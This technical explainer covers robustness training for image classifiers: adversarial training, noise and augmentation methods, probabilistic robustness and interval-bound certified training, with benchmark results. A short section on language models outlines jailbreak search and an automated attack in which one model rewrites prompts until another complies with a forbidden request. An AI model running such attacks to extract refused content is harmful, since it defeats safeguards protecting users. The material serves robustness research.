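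L∞ training may reduce accuracy in fog. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, a copy of the instructions and results of a public ranking of robust image classifiers, compares four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three networks trained for L∞ robustness classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. According to the same page, adversarial training helps on average across all the benchmark's corruptions. A manufacturer that trained against attacks would therefore have to test the fog row of its requirement separately, and could well find that performance in fog had got worse.

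The number and size of the attack steps determine most of the compute that adversarial training needs. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel from one end of the allowed range to the other. Each step needs its own gradient calculation, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. At that rate, five training runs with different seeds take as much compute as 45 ordinary runs.

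Good engineering can make adversarial training faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran Mądry and colleagues' public code on a single graphics card, and training took 83 hours. With a better learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a smaller network, seven-step training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy. One-step training took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%.

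Model size also has a large effect. A robust boundary has to stay outside a neighbourhood around each training point, which takes a more complicated function. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they learned the task without difficulty when trained on clean images. In the Ecosyste.ms list, three networks from one research paper, all trained with generated images, reached 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1% robust accuracy, from smallest to largest.

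This is a problem for aircraft computers, but developers can partly make up for a small network by training it longer. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a network half the most compute-efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same expected loss. One of their networks, with 79 million weights, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of computation.

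More training data improves both clean and robust accuracy. The extra images can be photographs or the output of another network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy. In a regulated product, the developer would also have to show that the generated images are correctly labelled and represent the operational design domain, which is easier for small pictures of frogs and lorries than for images of a runway at dusk.

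### Two ways the training fails

One-step training can collapse without any warning in its own loss. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with a strong PGD attack, using 50 steps and ten restarts:

| One-step training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Start at a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
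| Start at a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The networks in the first and last rows had learned to handle only the changes that the one-step attack makes. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while clean accuracy looks normal. A developer who plots only the training loss or the one-step accuracy can't see it. The remedy is to run PGD on a small batch of training images at intervals and stop training when the accuracy collapses. This gave 38.9% robust accuracy in the first case and 40.4% in the last, though clean accuracy was then only about 71%.

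Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more varied. Without it, the attack changes each pixel by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to the smaller average change that a random start produces, because a straight-line estimate of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. The last row of the table fits this explanation better, since that network was also trained with a random start, but with larger steps.

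Either way, a random start does not fully fix one-step training. At a budget of 16/255, the same paper reports 22.2% robust accuracy for one-step training with a random start and 30.7% for ten-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a few batches of PGD training reversed the collapse whenever it began, even without random starts. One-step training makes more sense for early experiments than for a component that needs approval, where the hours saved are hardly worth the risk.

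Multi-step training has a problem that develops more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and recorded the error on attacked test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at pass 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end. The loss on attacked training images kept falling while the test error rose, which is the sign of robust overfitting.

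Ordinary training seldom behaves this way, so the habit of training for as long as possible harms robustness here. On ImageNet, further training of a public robust network raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5% at a budget of 4/255. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, such as penalizing large weights and masking out parts of images, but none worked better on its own than stopping early. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled data worked better, cutting the robust error of a smaller network from about 47% to 40.2%.

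To stop early, the developer attacks a validation set during training and keeps the weights that do best. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images for this and got a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the weights by their error on the test set would have given 46.7%. The difference is only 0.2 points, so developers have little excuse for using the test set to choose weights. An assessor should ask which method produced a reported figure.

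Much of the reported advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training came from early stopping. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES. With the same architecture and attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain PGD training by stopping at the right time. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. TRADES remains a convenient way to set the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The attack used in the test can also make results misleading, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) is about cases where TRADES looked more robust than it was.

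### Progress on the benchmarks

Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The newer ones apply AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses to put networks on the same footing. The 2017 figure in this table comes from a weaker test and flatters that network somewhat:

| Year | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
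| 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | AutoAttack |
| 2021 | Larger network, extra data | 92.2% | 66.6% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | 500 million training samples, mostly generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which beat the previous record by about three points. They got there by measuring how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted this curve:

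loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Getting near that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 2024-era graphics processors. The paper's best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

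The 90% agrees with the study's estimate of human accuracy on the same attacked images, some of which no longer show the labelled object. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain, because the human figure comes from a small labelling study and the 90% comes from extending the curve many orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The curve also describes one family of networks with one training method, so a better method could have a different curve. The study does show fairly convincingly that gaining the next ten points by scaling up this recipe alone would take a very large amount of compute.

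No widely used later method has solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a 2026 paper that cites the study, still treats adversarial examples as unsolved. RobustBench may lag behind the research, since Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to its code as March 2025.

Results on ImageNet are lower, even at smaller perturbation budgets. In 2020, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four graphics cards. It reached 60.9% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, and 55.5% and 30.2% at 4/255. Ordinary ResNet-50s averaged 75.9% on clean images in the Google seed experiment. The 2020 figures come from a small network and a recipe designed to use little compute, so they shouldn't be taken as an upper limit. They do suggest that training on larger photographs with modest computing resources won't match CIFAR-10 results.

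### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Zhang and colleagues give a simple case in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. They divide a line into strips of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker with budget ε can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

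The example is sound, but it depends on true labels that change within the budget, the same defect as in a sticker allowance that turns a 3 into an 8. If the classes were more than 2ε apart, the neighbourhoods of examples from different classes would not overlap, and a single classifier could be perfectly accurate both with and without an attack. Most of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson and colleagues' labelling study still fitted their labels, so overlapping classes probably explain only a small part of the loss at 8/255.

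The better explanation for the rest is that robust classification needs more data and larger networks than developers usually provide. Two entries in the Ecosyste.ms list come from the same paper and use the same architecture. One has 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy, while the other, with extra training data, has 91.1% and 65.9%. The two accuracies could not both have risen if there were a fixed tradeoff between them. On the easy task of reading digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered the clean accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network by just 0.25 points.

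*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) turns this idea into a training method. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images. The robust network then trains on those labels and the real ones, with a penalty for changing its answers under attack. The added labels keep the robust network close to the ordinary one on clean images, where robust training would otherwise reduce accuracy.

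A developer with a fixed dataset and network still faces the trade-off. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied the weight on robustness for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and found that increasing it raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in both. Even the best network in the benchmark table scores about six percentage points below the nearly 100% that ordinary training achieves on clean CIFAR-10 images.

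The van's sign reader has to read at least 95% of signs correctly in clear air. If ordinary training gives 98%, adversarial training must not lower that by more than three points. A developer who reaches that limit can collect more images of signs or use a larger network before giving up on either row of the requirement.

### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 2/255. One approach is to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce answers it should refuse, and then train the model to refuse them. This covers only the kinds of prompt that the search finds. Another approach is to apply the gradient steps to the numbers inside the model that represent the text, but the resulting changes may not correspond to any real sentence.

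Attacks on these models can be very cheap. Robey describes an attack in which one language model writes and revises prompts until another complies with a forbidden request. In tests on 100 such requests, successful jailbreaks took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. The targets were models from 2024 and earlier, so the figures don't apply to current ones. There is also no agreed limit on the number of prompts, and judging automatically whether an attack worked is harder than comparing a label. Robey tested six automated judges against the majority vote of three experts before relying on one.

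## Training with noise and realistic disturbances

Sensor noise, motion blur and fog, which occur without an attacker, make up the first two rows of the speed-limit requirement. Developers can prepare a network for them by randomly disturbing its training inputs. This takes much less computation than adversarial training and usually leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. The main risk is that the network learns to handle only the disturbances in its training data.

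### Where the noise goes in

Developers can add noise at four points. Input noise imitates errors in a sensor's readings. Weight noise, which shifts the weights slightly during each update, can imitate rounding and memory errors in the hardware that will run the network. Activation noise disturbs the values that pass between layers. Its most common form is dropout, which sets a random share of those values to zero. Label noise gives some training examples a wrong label. It can make a network less confident, but it doesn't imitate any disturbance of the input, and an assessor would want a good reason for using it.

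The training loop for input noise is short:

1. Take a small batch of images and their labels.
2. For every pixel of every image, draw a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Add the numbers to the images, and keep the pixel values between black and white.
4. Calculate the loss from the network's outputs on the noisy images and the original labels.
5. Update the weights, and draw new noise the next time the same image comes up.

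Drawing new noise each time matters because the network could memorise a fixed noisy copy. Training with noise does not search for the worst change, so each update needs only one gradient calculation. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, reports timings for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One pass through the data took 3 seconds with either ordinary training or noise, and 30 seconds with PGD.

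### Bishop's result

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained what input noise does to a network. Take one input x, one output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². Add a small random ξ to the input, with mean 0 and variance η². The output becomes approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″

where y′ is the slope of the output and y″ its curvature. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero, and ξ² averages to η², which leaves

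½(y − t)² + ½η²(y′)² + ½η²(y − t)y″

The first term is the ordinary error. The third nearly vanishes at the end of training. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output at x is the average of the targets there, give or take an amount of order η², so the whole term is of order η⁴. The second term remains. For a network with many inputs and outputs it is

½η² Σ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

Training with small noise is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on how strongly the outputs react to the inputs. The noise variance sets the weight of the penalty.

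The approximation fails in several situations that matter in practice. The noise has to be small compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes, and a small value per pixel doesn't ensure this. Noise of 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1. The noise must also average to zero and be independent across inputs. Fog brightens dark pixels on average, and blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so the result covers neither. If the network is too small or there is too little data, the third term may not vanish.

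For the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice in classification, Bishop's penalty divides each squared slope by y(1 − y). With a logistic output, this equals y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the score fed into the logistic function. Because y(1 − y) is close to zero wherever the network is confident, training can remove much of the penalty by making the classifier more confident instead of less sensitive.

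Bishop pointed out that developers can also add the penalty directly to the loss instead of adding noise. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) gives a reason to do so. In the networks it covers, which predict how physical systems evolve, each new noise level requires recalculating the network's internal features, while a new penalty weight only rescales a stored matrix. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) proposes combining the noise and the penalty. For a large image classifier, noise is normally simpler, because the penalty needs the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel.

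### Why noise training does not stop an attacker

When a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per input shifts the score by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. An attacker who changes every input by 0.01 shifts it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

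Suppose a correct answer has a margin of 0.5. Noise would have to produce a shift of 50 standard deviations to flip the answer, which will never happen in a test, but an attacker can flip it by changing each input by only 0.005.

Training with this noise would hardly change the score either. The squared weights add up to 1, so Bishop's penalty is ½ × 0.01² × 1 = 0.00005, which is negligible next to the ordinary error. To shift the score by 1, random noise would need a standard deviation of 1 per input, which is the full range from black to white and would make any image unrecognizable.

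Experiments also show that training with noise gives little protection against adversarial attacks. In *PRBench*, a ResNet-18 trained with uniform noise had 94.2% clean accuracy but only 0.05% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same network trained with PGD had 83.8% clean accuracy and 49.5% under the attack. A manufacturer therefore can't use noise training as evidence for the sticker row of its requirement.

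### Stability training and AugMix

Plain noise training teaches the network the right label for a noisy image. Stability training instead penalises the network when a disturbance changes its output:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x′ is a disturbed copy of x, D measures the distance between the two outputs, and α sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES has the same form but searches for the worst x′.

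The method also works for networks that output quantities instead of classes. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, studied a prototype that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft from 216 load values. At about 45% of the 1,000 test points, a small change to the loads could push at least one output outside its permitted band. These violations involved about 40% of the outputs. The proposed training runs the network on both the original and the altered loads and adds a performance loss to a stability loss. In one version, the stability loss is zero if the output for the altered loads stays inside the band. This is close to what EASA means by stability, because it penalises only excessive changes. The altered loads come from attacks, so the method also borrows from adversarial training.

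AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed for images, uses a wider variety of disturbances:

1. Make three copies of the image, and apply to each a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again with a random weight.
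4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second mixed image.
5. Add a penalty to the ordinary loss if the network's outputs on the original and the two mixed images disagree.

The blending in steps 2 and 3 keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it. For the penalty, the computer averages the three sets of class probabilities into M, then averages how far each set p is from M:

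JS = ⅓ [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths each. The corruptions are kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy compression. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed every training operation that overlapped with a corruption, including changes to contrast and brightness.

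For one network, ordinary training gave an error of 26.9% on the corrupted images. Random chains of operations alone cut it to 17.0%, mixing the chains cut it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty cut it to 11.2%. With all three, the error on clean images was 4.9%, slightly below the 5.2% from ordinary training. An adversarially trained version of the network had errors of 26.2% on corrupted images and 17.1% on clean ones, so it was much less accurate on clean images and barely more robust to these disturbances.

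In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained on computer-generated images that they also repainted in other visual styles. They reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.1% for the best AugMix network, but only 50.9% on TinyImageNet-C, which has more classes. Their method combined well with some standard augmentations but not with others, so a developer can't simply combine every augmentation that has worked before. In 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* still described data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruptions.

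### Gains that do not transfer

These benchmark scores are useful evidence only if the gains carry over to disturbances outside the training data, and often they don't. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50s to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which looks similar to people. Training on many distortions didn't solve this. Networks trained on a mixture that left out one of the two noise types were 11% to 14% accurate on the missing type, compared with 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

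AugMix does better than this, but partly because its training disturbances resemble the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, noticed that overlaid, shifted copies of an image look like motion blur, so a developer can remove blur from the training operations and still train on something very similar. They measured how close the nearest training disturbance came to each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance clearly went with a lower error.

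They then built a second set of ImageNet corruptions, equally hard for an ordinary network but chosen to look different from the ones in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian in this table adds noise to square patches of the image, and DeepAugment distorts the image's representation inside another network:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
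| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the dissimilar set, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Broad mixtures seem to transfer better because a new disturbance is more likely to resemble one of the many they include.

Unlike a benchmark entry, the van is a regulated product whose requirement lists fog, so the manufacturer should train on fog. The danger is that the network learns the quirks of one fog simulator. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating disturbances like data and holding some dissimilar ones back for the final test. For the van, this would mean testing on real fog, or at least on fog from a simulator not used in training.

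### Simulated fog, blur and sensor faults

A simulation should apply disturbances in the order in which they occur. Fog acts on the light before it reaches the camera. A simple model is

x′ = T·x + (1 − T)·A

where A is the brightness of the fog and T is the share of contrast left at the sign's distance, calculated as for the requirement. For each training image, the van's manufacturer could draw a visibility of 200 metres or more and use the sign's actual distance. It would then blur the image according to a random permitted speed, and add sensor noise last. If it added the noise before the blur, the blur would smooth the noise away, and the network would train on cleaner images than the camera delivers.

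Rain and snow are harder to describe with formulas. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator, a second network that learns from examples to add weather to a clean image. A setting z controls how the weather looks. The simplest method draws z at random for each image. Another method needs more computation and uses ten steps of PGD to find the z that raises the classifier's loss most. This attack searches among plausible kinds of rain instead of arbitrary pixel changes.

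They trained a small network on 19,610 clean images of traffic signs in 14 classes, with five seeds per method, and tested it on rain and snow at five strengths. In the heaviest rain, the average accuracies were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| PGD on pixels, budget 8/255 | 54.0% |
| AugMix operations, without the usual penalty | 29.7% |
| Random rain, strength 5 | 59.2% |
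| Worst-case rain, strength 5 | 62.8% |
| Random rain, strength 2 | 66.1% |
| Worst-case rain, strength 2 | 70.2% |

AugMix would probably have done better with its disagreement penalty, which was missing here. The generator had also learned from examples of bad weather, which AugMix never uses. Even so, a general-purpose augmentation was much worse here than no augmentation, which a developer who looked only at CIFAR-10-C would not have expected. The strength of the training rain mattered more than the search for the worst case. In the heaviest snow, random and worst-case training both reached about 76%, and they differed by well under the variation between seeds, so random weather is the sensible place to start.

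For sensors other than cameras, SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a European project on port and airport security, recommends jitter, scaling, stretched time axes, missing values, random dropouts and injected faults to imitate worn sensors, communication delays and short outages. It gives no measurements of how much they help. Developers also have to decide which faults the network should tolerate. Training can help it cope with a few missing values, but if a sensor freezes completely, the data may no longer contain the right answer, and the surrounding system should detect the fault. SINTRA does this separately, by giving each sensor a trust score and ignoring sensors whose score falls sharply.

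### Training for most disturbances instead of the worst

Average noise training gives little weight to a rare bad draw, while adversarial training considers only the worst change, however unlikely. Probabilistic robustness lies between them. For one input, it is the probability that the network answers correctly when the disturbance δ comes from a stated distribution:

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y]

A requirement might then be that this probability is at least 99% for a given share of inputs. The number of random trials needed to support such a figure is decided at the measurement stage.

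Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed drawing several random disturbances of each image and minimising the average loss over the worst few. Suppose ten noisy copies of an image give nine losses of 0.1 and one of 3.0. Noise training minimises the mean, 0.39. Training on the worst 20% minimises (3.0 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55, which gives the one failure much more weight. Robey and colleagues reported a good balance between average and worst-case performance, with considerably less computation than adversarial training.

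The comparison in *PRBench* is less favourable. All four networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the two noise columns give the share of correctly classified images that stay correct when uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.1 disturbs each pixel:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Stay correct, noise 0.03 | Stay correct, noise 0.1 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 3 |
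| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 3 |
| Worst share of noise | 89.9% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 30 |

Training on the worst share took twenty times as long as plain noise training and did worse in every column. PGD training did best in both noise columns. *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggests that separate methods for it may have little practical use.

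That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network gets wrong without any noise, but a driver cares about all signs. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct images that stay correct under noise gives a rough accuracy for all images. At a noise level of 0.03, it is 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.1, the PGD-trained network does better, with 81% against 78%. The van's sensor noise stays below 0.035 and its requirement counts every sign, so noise training looks like the better choice for the first row.

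*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) deliberately gives up some worst-case robustness to gain probabilistic robustness. The method draws disturbed images at random, favouring those that stay close to the original and have a high loss, and gives the most extreme examples less weight in the update. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised the probability of staying correct under the strongest noise tested from 77.0% with PGD training to 80.6%, but the gain under the weakest noise was only 0.3 points. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%.

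The paper attributes part of this gain to the reduced weights, but the reduction seems too small to explain it. In the practical version, an image's weight is proportional to e^(−β·loss), with β = 0.001 as the example value, so an image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with no loss. Differences between training runs could explain some of the improvement, and a developer should repeat the comparison with several seeds before relying on it.

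Probabilistic robustness suits requirements where the disturbance is random and the hazard analysis allows a stated failure rate. It is the wrong goal for stickers, because an attacker does not choose them at random.

### Choosing the noise

The best source for the noise is the sensor itself. The manufacturer can point the camera at a fixed scene, record several hundred frames and calculate how much each pixel varies at each brightness and temperature. For the van's hot sensor, the 35 electrons in the earlier calculation apply to a white pixel, while a black one varies by only √(25 + 200) = 15 electrons. Adding noise of 0.035 everywhere would more than double the real noise in the dark parts of the image. Sharpening and compression inside the camera also spread noise across neighbouring pixels, which independent random numbers don't reproduce. The manufacturer can capture this effect by subtracting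 the average frame from each recorded frame and adding the differences to the training images.

The size of the noise can matter more than its shape. In *PRBench*, networks trained with Gaussian noise withstood Gaussian noise, and even uniform noise, better than networks trained with uniform noise (96.2% against 90.9% on uniform noise at a level of 0.08). The Gaussian noise was probably stronger, since it was also harder for the ordinary network at the same nominal level. Developers who compare noise types should match their standard deviations first.

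The developer can reasonably draw a new disturbance strength for every image, from zero to slightly above the required limit, and keep some undisturbed images in each batch. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues paired every disturbed image with its clean original and added the two losses. If training is unstable, the developer can start with weak noise and raise the maximum strength over the first passes through the data. The rain results are a reason to also try a maximum below the required limit. Noisy data may also take longer to learn. Geirhos and colleagues got better accuracy on uniform noise after 200 passes than after 100, and warned that the extra passes might explain much of the apparent benefit of mixing distortions.

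A network trained with too much noise usually loses accuracy on the clean training images, not just on the validation set, because it can no longer fit the task. Another sign of too much noise is that people can't label the disturbed images. Some operations change the correct label without making the image look damaged. Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that makes a bird look like another species. Similarly, mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into a "keep right" sign. More variety can also reduce robustness. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the error on corrupted images rose from 11.2% to 13.3%.

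The wrong noise is hard to notice because training appears to go well. The clearest sign is a network that handles simulated noise but does worse on recorded frames with the same measured noise level. Another sign is a gain in one row of the requirement with a loss in another, so the manufacturer should test every row on the validation set after each change to the noise, even the rows the change was not meant to affect.

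## Training for robustness that can be proved

Adversarial training and noise training can both produce a network that passes every test its developer runs, but neither gives a proof of robustness. Developers can instead train the network so that a mathematical guarantee is practical to calculate. The three main approaches are training on interval bounds, limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, and randomised smoothing. Researchers report proved accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof succeeds at the stated budget.

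### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. For a single image, each neuron is either on or off, and the network reduces to a weighted sum. Over a perturbation set, some neurons are on for some images and off for others. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provable networks, notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which rules it out for large networks that need an answer in real time.

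Adversarial training does little to make a network's robustness provable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an L∞ budget of 2/255. It classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. They gave a verification program 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it could not prove robustness for any of them, although the network may well be robust on most. A second network with the same architecture, trained to be provably robust, reached a proved accuracy of 65.1%.

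### Interval bound training

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, calculates a range for every neuron instead of a single value. Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value combines the smallest a with the largest b, and its highest value does the reverse:

lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1

highest: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9

The range is [−0.1, 0.9] before the ReLU and [0, 0.9] after it. A computer gets the first range faster from its midpoint, 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, and its half-width, 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The half-width is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This same quantity determined how far the one-step attack could shift a score.

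For one neuron this range is exact. The trouble starts when the next layer combines several neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes a − b, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second. Let this output be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so the answer is safe as long as the output stays below zero. Interval arithmetic gives

[0 − 2 × 0.5, 0.9 − 2 × 0.1] = [−1.0, 0.7]

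and the proof fails. The true range is [−0.3, −0.1], so the answer is in fact safe. The upper bound of 0.7 needs the first neuron at its highest value, where a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, and the second neuron at its lowest, where a is 0.4 and b is 0.3. Both cannot happen at once, but the intervals no longer contain that information. Every further layer adds errors of this kind. If each layer widened the ranges by a factor of five, as the first neuron does here, a half-width of 0.1 would grow to nearly a million after ten layers.

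Training can remove much of this looseness. Over most of the range, the output above equals −b, because the two terms in a cancel. A network that computed −b directly would give almost the same answers, and its interval would be exactly [−0.3, −0.1]. Interval bound training rewards weights of this simpler kind:

1. For each training image, set the range of every pixel to its value plus or minus ε.
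2. Calculate the ranges layer by layer up to the class scores.
3. Take the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Calculate the ordinary loss from these pessimistic scores.
5. Update the weights to lower that loss.

The loss in step 4 is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, while PGD gives a lower bound. If the pessimistic scores still favour the right class, that already proves the model is robust for that image.

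At the start of training, the ranges are so wide that the network learns little. Sven Gowal's team, which introduced the method in 2018, therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data and shifted weight from the clean loss to the interval loss. Later researchers dropped that shift as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that the shift was needed for the best results.

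### Mixing bounds with attacks

An obvious improvement is to use tighter bounds. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines, so that it can express the output in terms of the original inputs. In the example, the first neuron's output is at most 0.9 × (2a − 3b) + 0.09. Substituting this into the final output gives

0.9 × (2a − 3b) + 0.09 − 2 × (a − b) = −0.2a − 0.7b + 0.09

This is at most −0.06, so CROWN proves what plain intervals could not. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last step.

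Surprisingly, networks trained only on tighter bounds tend to perform worse than networks trained on plain intervals. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights move, which makes the loss hard to minimise. The other is that interval training produces networks for which the intervals are tight, as in the example that computes −b.

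More recent methods keep the intervals but use them less strictly. SABR runs an attack on the image, places a small box around the altered image it finds, and calculates intervals for that box only. The ranges stay narrow, so the network keeps more of its accuracy. MTL-IBP simply adds the two losses:

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under PGD)

Neither loss is a true upper bound any more, because each omits or gives less weight to part of the perturbation set. A developer who uses one of these methods has no proof of robustness when training ends and must run a separate verification program over the full set.

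Melis and colleagues replace the PGD loss with adversarial distillation. They train a teacher network with PGD, then train a student network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. The interval loss keeps the student's robustness provable. If the target were the label alone, the loss would keep falling as the right class's score moved further ahead of the others, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. The teacher's probabilities instead set a finite gap. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering α from 0.05 towards 0.0005 raised clean accuracy. Proved accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little weight.

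The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 under L∞ budgets. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned each method, and the last from Melis and colleagues:

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Proved, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Proved, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
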